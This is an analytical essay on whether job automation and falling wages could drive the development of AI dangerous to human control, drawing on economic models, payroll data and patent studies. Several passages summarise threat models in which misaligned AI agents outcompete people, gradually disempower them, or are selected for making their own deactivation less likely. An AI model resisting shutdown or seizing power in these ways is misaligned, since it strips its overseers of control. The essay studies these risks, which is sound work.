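# Labour-replacing automation as a pathway to advanced AI risk

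## The claim and its separate steps

Labour-replacing automation is technology that does a task or job in place of a person, rather than helping the person do it. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) claim that this kind of automation, together with the fall in the value of human labour that may follow, would drive the development of AI dangerous enough to threaten human control or survival. Worry about job losses alone is now mainstream. Carnegie Endowment (2026), in an overview of the debate, quoted Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The claim that job losses would lead to a loss of human control is much less settled and involves several separate steps.

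A hypothetical freight firm illustrates how the claim is supposed to work. The firm employs forty accountants at a full cost of $100,000 each, or $4 million a year. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) offers a system that can reconcile accounts, chase unpaid invoices and close the books every month, for $800,000 a year. The firm buys it, keeps four accountants to check the output, and saves $2.8 million a year. The other thirty-six compete for work with accountants from other freight firms, and some accept lower pay. Meanwhile, the developer uses this contract and thousands like it to raise money from investors, which it spends on computing power for its next training run. The next model can do the work of the four remaining accountants and much of the work of the developer's own engineers. Eventually this process produces a model that could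 do enormous harm, and by then many of the people who would like to stop it can no longer threaten to stop working.

### What the terms cover

The claim depends heavily on what "replace" means. Cash machines took over one task of bank tellers, and the tellers moved on to other tasks. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes an imaginary cash machine that also runs the bank's computers, helps plan its business and advises each customer on money, all for less than the staff cost. A bank with that machine would seem to have little reason to employ anyone.

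Devaluation of labour means a lasting fall in the real wage that people can earn by working, which can happen without unemployment. *Technological Unemployment*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses that term for workers whom automated systems displace and who then cannot find new jobs. But if the thirty-six accountants all found jobs as drivers or carers at two thirds of their old pay, their labour would have lost value even though none of them was unemployed. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues, against economic optimists, that a labour market can stay "employed" while it becomes structurally worse for workers.

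The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, can mislead in the opposite direction. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while total pay rises from 60 to 80, the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, but average pay rises by a third if the number of workers stays the same.

Dangerous advanced AI here means AI able to cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because it is misaligned (it pursues goals its makers did not intend) or because somebody misuses it. A bookkeeping program does not meet this definition, even if it replaces many bookkeepers.

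### Four claims that need separate evidence

The wage claim is that a change in the price of labour changes the incentive to automate. This effect adds to the danger only if it pushes firms to automate more, which is not obvious. Once accountants' wages fall, for example, a freight firm saves less by replacing them. A defender of the claim would also have to show that firms respond strongly enough to affect what AI developers build.

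The funding claim is that investors pay to train more capable AI models because they expect savings on labour. Testing it requires evidence of what investors expect in return and of whether the training would be funded without the prospect of those savings. Evidence that developers earn money from office work would not be enough to establish the claim. The same training run might have been funded a year later for advertising, military or scientific purposes.

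The capability claim is that a system able to do whole jobs has the abilities that make AI dangerous. A model that closes a company's accounts by itself has to keep to a plan for weeks, operate other software, deal with people who don't answer their email and correct its own mistakes. Anton Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that developers have a commercial reason to build such systems, because systems that work coherently and independently over long periods give them the best protection from competitors. It remains an open question whether these abilities are enough for a model to cause mass harm.

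In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Holden Karnofsky considers how capable AI would have to be to cause lasting unemployment. If AI made truck drivers unnecessary, he points out, some three million Americans would find other jobs, as displaced workers have done for centuries. To keep them unemployed, AI would have to outperform them at essentially everything anyone would pay for, including care work and intricate manual tasks. AI that versatile is probably not far from AI that could do everything successful scientists and engineers do, which Karnofsky sees as the threat to human survival. His argument supports the capability claim but calls the order of events into question. An AI scientist might need neither dexterous hands nor much social skill, so he sees a solid chance that it arrives before low-skilled workers become unemployable.

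The leverage claim is that people whose labour nobody needs lose the power to restrain AI development. *The Intelligence Curse* compares them to the citizens of resource-rich states, whose rulers neglect the population because they live off natural resources instead of taxes on work. Leicht thinks a universal basic income would not necessarily fix this, since a government could stop paying it once the recipients had lost their leverage. A defender of the claim would have to show that the power to restrain AI depends more on labour than on votes, courts or property, and that people would lose this power before the dangerous model arrived.

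Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Wages might have no effect on automation even as investors keep funding it. The funding might come from elsewhere, and a model built for office work could still be dangerous. If office models proved harmless, accountants would still have lost their bargaining power. The wage and funding claims concern how fast AI develops, the capability claim concerns what kind of systems result, and the leverage claim concerns how likely it is that anyone can stop the development.

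Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe most of the steps from job losses to loss of human control. They write that companies will have to replace employees with AI or lose to rivals that do, just as a clothing maker with manual looms could not keep up with those using industrial ones. The AI agents would work around the clock, and their owners could copy them at will. They could also do AI research. Ten thousand copies of a world-class researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a human, might make decades of progress in a few months, and people would no longer be driving it.

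Hendrycks and colleagues add a selection mechanism, in which competition determines which AI systems spread. The ability to automate labour may help a system spread, as may the ability to act autonomously or make its own deactivation less likely. This would be a causal route from the labour market to dangerous traits, though they support it mostly by analogy with biological evolution. Mass unemployment is a side effect in their account. It makes people poorer and more dependent on the owners of AI systems, but the automated research would go ahead without it.

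80,000 Hours makes a looser connection. It describes widespread automation as the "backdrop" that makes other risks more likely and harder to deal with. An AI system trying to disempower people could do so more easily if companies had already given it crucial roles in the economy. But 80,000 Hours also says that the risks do not depend on widespread automation, since somebody could use AI to design a bioweapon even if it automates little human work. Its claim is therefore that automation aggravates a danger that has other sources, which is weaker and easier to believe than the claim that automation produces the danger.

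### Cause, catastrophe or common cause

People who link job automation to extinction make different claims. Some mean that automation brings dangerous AI into being, and others mean that losing nearly all jobs would itself be the catastrophe. Unemployment and extinction could also share a cause and so tend to arrive together. These claims are easy to confuse. The campaign site *Keep the Future Human* opens with the demand that "we must not build AI to replace humans" and moves straight on to losing control of the future, so "replace" could mean either taking people's jobs or ending the species.

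The common-cause view has its clearest statement in an essay of April 2026. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, begins with a short version of the argument for extinction:

1. People will make AI that can do everything better than humans.
2. They will turn it into agents that act independently in the world and do what they want.
3. They will not manage to make those agents want the right things.

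People who share the world with more capable agents whose goals differ from theirs will find it harder to gain wealth and power, and harder to use them for their own purposes. Grace regards an AI that deliberately kills everyone as an extreme case of this familiar pattern. People ordinarily turn competence into influence by earning salaries, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. More competent agents would outdo them at all of these. She writes that exclusion from paid work alone would be an "excruciating upheaval" but probably would not lead to extinction. She finds it implausible, though, that humans could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy and persuasion, so unemployment would be the most visible part of a general loss of power.

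Grace allows that unemployment could come without extinction if people built AI that cared about them in the right way, and that an extremely competent AI could decide to exterminate everyone while they still had jobs. In many cases, though, she thinks unemployment and extinction are the same issue. She compares asking which one worries a person more to asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

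Readers who replied on LessWrong to *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* found more ways the first exception could arise, including a ban on AI after an economic crisis and a failed attempt by AI systems to take over. One reader argued that total unemployment would not literally kill everyone, because even if a single person controlled all the AI doing all the jobs and shared nothing, that person and their family would still eat. The reader added that if the AI systems had agency beyond their owners' instructions, the subject would no longer be unemployment. This seems right, and it shows how much the argument depends on Grace's third premise. Grace makes a similar point in a companion essay, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), writing that a flood of cheap cognitive labour would by itself be "actively great". The danger, in Grace's view, comes from combining it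 with new agents who receive most of that labour and whose values do not favour a long human future.

A common cause would not support the claim that automation leads to dangerous AI. If a government forbade firms to dismiss anyone on account of AI, the freight company would keep its forty accountants. But a developer that could find money elsewhere would go on building agents more competent than people, with goals that nobody knows how to set. All three of Grace's premises would still be true, and slowing job loss would not have reduced the danger. The law would help only if it also cost the developer revenue it could not replace, which requires the funding claim to be true, or kept workers strong enough to force a halt, which requires the leverage claim. A measure that acted on the AI systems themselves could reduce both harms, because it would act before either occurred. Even if the two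 harms only share a cause, durable mass unemployment would be a warning sign, since it would be strong evidence that the first premise was coming true.

### Unemployment as the lesser problem

Many people working on AI safety long treated unemployment as a separate, smaller problem, partly because losing a job is less serious than being killed. They also expected automation to create wealth, and thought that a superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive domains) with the goal of helping people could keep them comfortable fairly easily. 80,000 Hours accepts that widespread unemployment is a serious possibility with severe consequences, but thinks that focusing on it misses "an even bigger story".

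In a long online debate, dissenters argued that the loss of people's economic value is what makes AI deadly. In their view, as long as people remain competitive at most tasks, AI systems have a reason to trade with them, or at worst to enslave them, and no reason to let them starve. Their opponents replied with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. People could therefore still find work even if AI outperformed them. That is true, but the principle does not guarantee that their wages would be enough to buy food.

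People who own land could live off it even then, so long as AI systems respect property, and this was the main disagreement between the two camps. If an AI takes the land instead of buying it, the result is closer to a war than a recession, and "unemployment" does not describe it well. An AI that can be relied on to respect property could probably be made to respect tax law too, and taxes could then keep people without work from starving. The dissenters had a point that few people own enough capital to live on, but it does not follow that unemployment is what would kill the rest.

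Jess Whittlestone, who leads AI policy work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reopened the question in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. She starts with a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman intelligence might threaten humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Twitter users mocked the senator for it. Two years later, Whittlestone wondered whether the threat to jobs and the threat to humanity's existence were so different.

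Whittlestone's argument draws on research into gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence through many small replacements. If AI systems do most cognitive work better than people, human labour may become a smaller part of the economy instead of moving to new tasks as it did after earlier inventions. People who contribute little to an economy have little influence over it. AI systems would make more and more of its decisions, and the economy might eventually stop maintaining the supply chains that humans need to survive. She says this rests on debatable assumptions, including that people could not keep some high-level control. One reader disputed an earlier step, arguing that new technologies keep creating kinds of mental work that nobody could have predicted, such as programming.

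In this account, unlike in Grace's, job loss is a cause of catastrophe. AI that was merely good enough to do the jobs would be sufficient if it did nearly all of them, even if models did not become ever more dangerous. Protecting certain jobs could therefore reduce the risk directly. Whittlestone suggests looking for work in politics, the economy and infrastructure that humans should keep doing to preserve humanity's power as a whole, whatever the effect on the individuals who do it. Income support meets a different need. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) focuses on financial help because that is the more tractable problem, and adds that there is dignity in work. Whittlestone is worried about power, and she admits that she does not know what an economy would look like in which people kept power without having jobs.

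## Whether automation would make human labour worth less

The thirty-six accountants who lose their jobs at the freight firm become permanently poorer only if the other work open to them pays badly. Machines have displaced workers for two centuries while pay has risen, so anyone who expects AI to make labour worth less has to explain what would be different this time. Korinek and Suh (2024) give a precise answer in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task a human can.

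### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh break all work down into tasks much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and reading their faces. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they would measure by the compute a machine needs for each one. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little compute, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. At any moment, machines can do tasks up to a certain level of complexity as well as people can, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level rises steadily as computing improves.

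The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. This is why automation raises wages at first. If machines take over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half. Machine work becomes plentiful while human work limits production, so an extra hour of human work is worth more than before.

But automation also crowds workers into fewer and fewer tasks. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, compute, factories) and L the amount of labour, in units such that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Labour earns more than capital only as long as

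K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

If capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks and labour over the rest, each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. While L/(1 − Φ) is smaller than K/Φ, labour is scarce and earns a premium. The premium disappears once the two are equal. With any further automation, some people return to tasks that machines also do, and are paid what it would cost to have a machine do them.

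Korinek and Suh illustrate this with an economy that has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can make up for another, at a low 0.2. The condition then fails when Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91%. With one unit of labour and productivity set to 1, output is Y = [Φ⁵/K⁴ + (1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4) and the wage is [Y(1 − Φ)]⁵. Putting in numbers gives:

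| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage rises with every advance in automation, almost sevenfold in total, until machines do four fifths of the tasks. It then loses about 85% of its value as the automated share rises by another nine percentage points.

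The example unrealistically holds the amount of capital fixed. Automation makes investment more profitable, so people build more machines, and that makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation, and the outcome depends on how many difficult tasks remain.

If there is no upper limit to how complex tasks can be, some work always remains for people, and the effect on wages depends on how fast that work shrinks. With the parameters Korinek and Suh use for their simulations, wages grow by 2% a year if the fraction of human-only tasks shrinks by 1% a year, which is similar to what rich countries have experienced over the past century. Faster automation raises wage growth until the fraction shrinks by 9% a year. Beyond that, capital accumulates too slowly to keep pace with automation, and wage growth slows.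 Wages still grow by 12% a year if the fraction shrinks by 12%, but by only 2% if it shrinks by 17%. Above 18% a year, wages fall to what an equivalent amount of capital earns and stay there.

Task complexity may instead have an upper limit, which Korinek and Suh find plausible because a human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. In that case machines eventually do every task, Φ reaches 1, and the right-hand side of the condition becomes infinite, so no amount of saving can satisfy it. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after twenty years and after five, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In the slower case wages grow a little, then collapse before machines can do every task. In the faster case they collapse after about three years. With the parameters used, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, so workers lose nearly two thirds of their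 pay while the economy grows by 18% a year.

In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, but around the ninth year enough capital has built up for them to recover. So even a severe fall in wages would not prove that human labour had permanently lost value.

Some of their extensions make the outlook for workers worse. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, the shortage holds back capital accumulation, and wages eventually fall even if tasks have no upper limit. In a simulation where the scarce resource accounts for 10% of income and automation proceeds at its traditional pace, wages peak after about ten years. Other extensions improve the outlook. For example, people might insist on human priests and judges, and enough such jobs would keep labour scarce after full automation became possible.

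In the model, automation advances at a fixed rate whatever workers cost, so the model can't be used to test whether cheap labour would slow it down. The model also assumes that a single household owns all the labour and all the capital. That household gets richer while its wage collapses, but a person without savings would have the same fall in wages and no income from capital to offset it.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

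Optimists reply that workers have received 50 to 60% of national income for at least two hundred years, even though machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. The printing press automated the most laborious part of making a book, and books became so cheap that many more people found work as authors. Farm machinery made food cheaper, and families spent the savings on textiles and cars, which took workers to make. Investment also gave each worker more equipment, which people had to build and maintain.

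This is good evidence about partial automation, and it fits Korinek and Suh's model, in which labour stays scarce until late in the process. The disagreement is about new jobs, which Korinek and Suh think recombine old mental operations. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and trying again, all of which people could do long before chatbots existed. An AI system that had mastered every underlying operation could do a new job as soon as somebody invented it. We can't infer what happens when machines master all of these operations from two centuries in which they mastered only some.

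A second argument for optimism rests on comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system running on one server can audit 20 accounts or process 100 invoices in an hour, while an accountant can audit one account or process ten invoices. To process ten invoices, the AI has to give up two audits, while the accountant gives up only one. If servers are scarce, the firm does best to leave some invoices to the accountant, and would pay up to the value of two audits for an hour of this work. Less skilled people have always earned a living alongside more skilled ones in this way, because someone who teaches at a university can't spend the same hours on an assembly line.

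However, the firm could rent a second server. If that costs $2 an hour, the AI can process ten invoices for 20 cents, and nobody will pay the accountant more than 20 cents an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, but the accountant earns only $1.60 for an eight-hour day. Competition from other people never had quite this effect, because employers could not order another million skilled workers when wages rose, and each worker needed to earn enough to eat. Manual workers may be safe for longer because robot bodies take materials and time to build, but firms can build more of those too.

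Wages therefore cannot exceed the cost of the machine time needed to do the same work, and in Korinek and Suh's model they fall to that level.

A wage of 20 cents an hour would be enough to live on if food and housing became cheap enough. Machines could probably lower the price of much of what people buy, but the owners of servers and robots would bid against people for land and energy. It is quite possible that human labour will always be worth something but that nobody will be able to live on wages alone.

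### Weak links

How soon any of this could happen depends on how tightly the remaining human tasks hold the economy back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Suppose that machines could do, in unlimited quantities, all the tasks that now account for a fraction s of national income. Output would then grow by a factor of

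(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5 an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at about a third of the economy. An infinite supply of that would raise output by 50%, or by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, because somebody still has to do everything else.

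In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation accelerates itself because research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In the January 2026 version, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti lowered the 2060 figure to 13% in March. In Jones's (2026) slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the gains are 4% by 2040 and 15% by 2060.

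These numbers assume that machines keep improving as they have since 1950. If all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth in the March version would reach nearly 10% a year by 2040, and incomes would approach infinity before 2060 unless humans still had to do some essential tasks. In the May slides, growth in this scenario reaches 13% by 2040. A reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

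Weak links can be very good for the people who do them. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If people always do a few per cent of tasks, everything else becomes so abundant that labour's share of income rises towards 100%. If machines eventually do all tasks, it falls to zero. In an intermediate case, it settles at roughly 63%. When machines improve at their historical rate, economic growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so workers could learn very little from healthy growth figures about which case they were in.

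Jones applies the same reasoning to single occupations. Hinton advised in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones thinks automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its pay, while automating all of them lowers it, as he expects to happen to Uber drivers. At the freight firm, the four accountants who still check the books might earn more, while the other thirty-six earn less.

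I would not put much weight on the exact forecasts.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". On their main estimate, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halve ChatGPT's figures for the rate of automation, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

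The theory of weak links also matters for safety because, as Jones points out, breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help somebody hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Large economic gains require machines to take over the vast majority of tasks, but a catastrophe doesn't, so a dangerous model could appear while most people still had well-paid work.

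### Employment and pay up to June 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

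Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job displacement.

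The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where users mostly worked with its help. One would expect this pattern if labour-replacing automation were the cause.

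Changes in remote work might also explain the gap, because many of the jobs that AI can affect can be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a measure of remote work by Lambert and Schindler. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduces this to 15 points, so remote work doesn't explain much. Adjusting instead for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9 points. Adjusting for remote work, education and interest rates together leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The education result is hard to interpret, because graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the book knowledge that new graduates offer.

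Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that reported a 16% decline, accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but think the diagnosis is flawed. But a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economic institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

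Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would not amount to a general fall in the value of labour. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and their total employment fell by only about 2%, because occupations less exposed to AI took on more of them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) notes that the adjustment has so far appeared in jobs and not in base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. A graduate who settles for a worse-paid job in a less exposed occupation has lost earning power, but figures on base pay within each group of occupations might not show this loss.

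A general fall in wages would also be hard to detect with studies of this kind. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes several prominent ones that, like the ADP study, compare occupations by their exposure to AI. If displaced accountants became drivers and pushed down drivers' pay, workers in both exposed and unexposed occupations would be worse off, but the difference between them might shrink. Evidence of a general devaluation would have to show real pay falling for a long time across most occupations, including those that AI can't yet do.

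## Whether cheaper labour speeds or slows automation

As accountants' pay falls, a freight firm saves less by replacing them. This counts against the simplest version of the causal claim, in which automation lowers wages and lower wages then lead to more automation.

In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) give a rule for how a firm chooses between workers and machines. Let W be the hourly wage, γ the number of units of a task a worker finishes in an hour, and R the cost of having a machine do one unit. A unit of human work then costs W/γ. If a machine can do the task, the firm pays R or W/γ, whichever is lower. If no machine can do it, the firm pays W/γ, however high that is.

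An accountant who costs $50 an hour and reconciles two accounts an hour costs $25 per account. If an AI system can do the work for $22 per account, the firm buys the system. If wages then fall by a fifth, the accountant costs $20 per account, and firms that haven't yet bought the system will keep their accountants. But firms would still buy a system that cost 20 cents per account, and they would keep their accountants at either wage if no system could do the work. The fall in pay changes the decision only if a capable system exists and costs nearly as much as the person.

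This rule describes how firms choose among existing machines. The wage claim is also about what people invent, and the most direct evidence on that comes from factory machinery.

### Automation patents in 41 countries

Companies that build factory machines should earn more from labour-replacing ones when their customers' workers are expensive. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, tests whether high labour costs also lead these companies to invent more labour-replacing machines.

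Patent offices label each patent with codes for its technology, but they have no general code for automation, so Hémous and colleagues first had to work out which patents involved it. They searched about 268,000 European machinery patent applications for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and words beginning with "automat". For each technology code, they calculated what fraction of the patents contained such a term. They counted a code as automation if the fraction was above 48%, which only the top 5% of codes reached. They could then use the codes to classify machinery patents from all over the world, even when they didn't have a patent's text. This misclassifies some individual patents, but the wording of a hundred or more patents is a much better guide than one applicant's choice of words.

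The classification seems meaningful, since American industries whose machinery was more automation-heavy had larger falls in routine work and in the labour share between 1980 and 1998.

Machine makers sell abroad, so the wages that matter to them are those their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues had no direct data on these wages, so they inferred each firm's markets from the countries where it had patented its machines between 1971 and 1994, since a firm usually pays for a patent only where it expects to sell. They used this patent history to weight manufacturing labour costs across 41 countries, giving larger economies somewhat more weight, and calculated separate averages for workers without a high-school diploma and workers with a college degree.

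If one German toolmaker sold mostly to the United States and another mostly to France, a rise in American wages would therefore affect the first much more. Comparing firms from the same country prevents a recession or tax reform at home from distorting the result.

Hémous and colleagues studied 3,236 firms that filed just over half of the world's internationally protected automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011. A 1% rise in low-skill wages led to between 2% and 5% more automation patents two years later. The same firms' other machinery patents barely responded, so a general boom in demand for machines is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also randomly swapped economic histories between countries 4,000 times. The estimates from the swapped data centred on zero, and in eight of nine versions of the analysis, the real estimate for low-skill wages was too large to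 be easily explained by chance.

High-skill wages had an opposite effect of about the same size. Skilled people program, operate and maintain automated equipment, so paying them more makes the equipment more expensive to use.

### The Hartz reforms

Germany's Hartz reforms, introduced between 2003 and 2005, provide a test of what happens when labour gets cheaper. They loosened the rules on temporary work, subsidised wages for people who had trouble finding jobs, lowered social contributions on low-paid work and cut long-term unemployment benefits. Low-skill labour costs stagnated while high-skill costs kept rising.

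Hémous and colleagues studied foreign firms that sold machines to Germany, and left out German firms because the reforms could have affected them in other ways. Before the reforms took effect, automation patents had grown slightly faster at firms with more exposure to the German market. After 2005 the trend reversed. By 2010, automation patenting at a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany had fallen by about 27% relative to a firm with no German market.

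The direction of this effect supports the theory, but its size is hard to explain. In the 2024 version, Hémous and colleagues compare it with their main results. Low-skill pay in Germany fell by 12.3% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world. With an elasticity of 2.5, this implies a 31% fall in automation patents. However, that calculation seems to fit a firm that sells only in Germany. For a firm with a tenth of its market there, the wage change would matter roughly a tenth as much, and its patents should have fallen by about 3%. Either the reforms also affected machine makers through something other than wages, or the estimate is imprecise. The gap began to close after 2010, so the effect may have been temporary, although the Great Recession makes those years hard to interpret.

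Evidence on minimum wages also suggests that higher labour costs encourage automation. In data from 22 countries, machine makers generally patented more automation technology when their customers had to pay higher minimum wages, though the estimates based only on foreign markets are less certain.

If expensive labour induces automation, as these results suggest, cheaper labour should weaken the motive to automate. Wages would then affect automation, but in the opposite direction from the one the pathway to dangerous AI requires, in which cheaper labour speeds automation up.

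### Replacing workers or equipping them

Economists have long disagreed about whether expensive labour encourages invention. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, reviews the debate. John Hicks wrote in 1932 that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. H. J. Habakkuk used the same idea to explain why industry mechanised faster in nineteenth-century America than in Britain, where labour was less scarce. Robert Allen has argued that high wages drove the Industrial Revolution in Britain. The spinning jenny spread quickly there and slowly in France and India, where it would have saved less money. According to Mark Elvin, people in fourteenth-century China spun hemp on a sophisticated wheel but never used it for cotton and later abandoned it, largely because labour was so cheap.

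There is also a good argument that scarce labour slows technological progress. When labour is scarce, fewer workers are available to use a new machine, and high wages leave firms with less profit to spend on one. In most standard models of economic growth, these effects outweigh any that speed progress up.

Acemoglu argues that the effect of cheaper labour on automation depends on how a new technology changes the marginal product of labour, meaning how much one extra worker adds to output. He calls a technology strongly labour-saving if improvements to it lower this amount, and strongly labour-complementary if they raise it. Scarce labour encourages labour-saving technology and discourages labour-complementary technology.

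Cheap labour should shift invention away from replacing people and towards equipping them. In a warehouse, for example, each robot that picks goods off the shelves makes another human picker less useful, while a better handheld scanner makes each picker more useful. If wages fall and the warehouse hires more pickers, it will need more scanners and fewer robots.

But Acemoglu warns that the relationship can differ between periods and industries. He thinks it may be more plausible to regard technology in general as complementary to labour, since it has raised wages over the long run, even if the machines of the Industrial Revolution were labour-saving. In models where machines take over tasks that people used to do, technology tends to be labour-saving, and labour-replacing AI probably would be too.

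### A correction that can fail

Acemoglu and Restrepo build this reasoning into a model of the whole economy. Scientists can work on automating existing tasks or on inventing new ones in which people have an advantage. Automating a task is worth more when doing it with labour costs far more than doing it with capital. A wave of automation narrows that gap, so some scientists switch to inventing new tasks, and employment and the labour share then recover.

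New tasks have mattered a great deal in practice. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about 60% of the roughly 50 million jobs added in the United States between 1980 and 2015 were associated with the faster growth of occupations with many new job titles.

How far employment and the labour share recover depends on what started the wave of automation. If it was a chance run of inventions, both return to their old levels. If automation has become permanently easier relative to inventing new tasks, the force behind the recovery still stops the decline, but both settle at a lower level.

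It fails altogether if capital is cheap enough in the long run. In the model, the cost of capital depends largely on how patient people are, because patient people save more and accept a lower return. Above a certain threshold of patience, capital is so cheap that labour is too expensive even in the newest tasks. Inventing new tasks is then no longer profitable, and machines eventually do everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare this outcome to the economist Wassily Leontief's warning that workers could be replaced as horses were, though horses had no comparative advantage in new and complex tasks.

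A steady fall in the price of AI would push towards that outcome by making machine work cheaper. In the model, all capital is equally productive in every task and has one rental price, which is constant in the long run, so AI prices are not represented directly. The model also assumes that people have an advantage in any new tasks scientists invent. Korinek and Suh's argument about new jobs is a reason to doubt that assumption.

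### A month's reprieve

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to the summary of a September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The report, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, was published by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Emberson and Roodman used five tests of mathematics, science and games, and looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, gives the example of an OpenAI model from January 2025 that answered doctoral-level science questions at a cost of 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another model matched its score for 0.04 cents a question.

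Suppose a difficult account takes an accountant an hour and costs the freight firm $50. An AI system can do the same work, but it needs so many attempts that it costs $500. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the AI's cost reaches $50 after 10.8 months and the firm switches. If wages fall by a fifth in the meantime, the AI's cost has to reach $40, which takes 11.8 months, so the wage cut delays the switch by one month.

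The AI's starting price makes no difference to this delay, provided that it starts above the old wage. If wages fall by a fraction c and AI becomes g times cheaper every year, the delay in years is

ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(g)

With c at 0.2 and g at 13, this is 0.087 years, or 32 days. If wages halved, the firm would wait only about 99 days longer. Wages would have to fall by 92% every year to keep pace with the AI.

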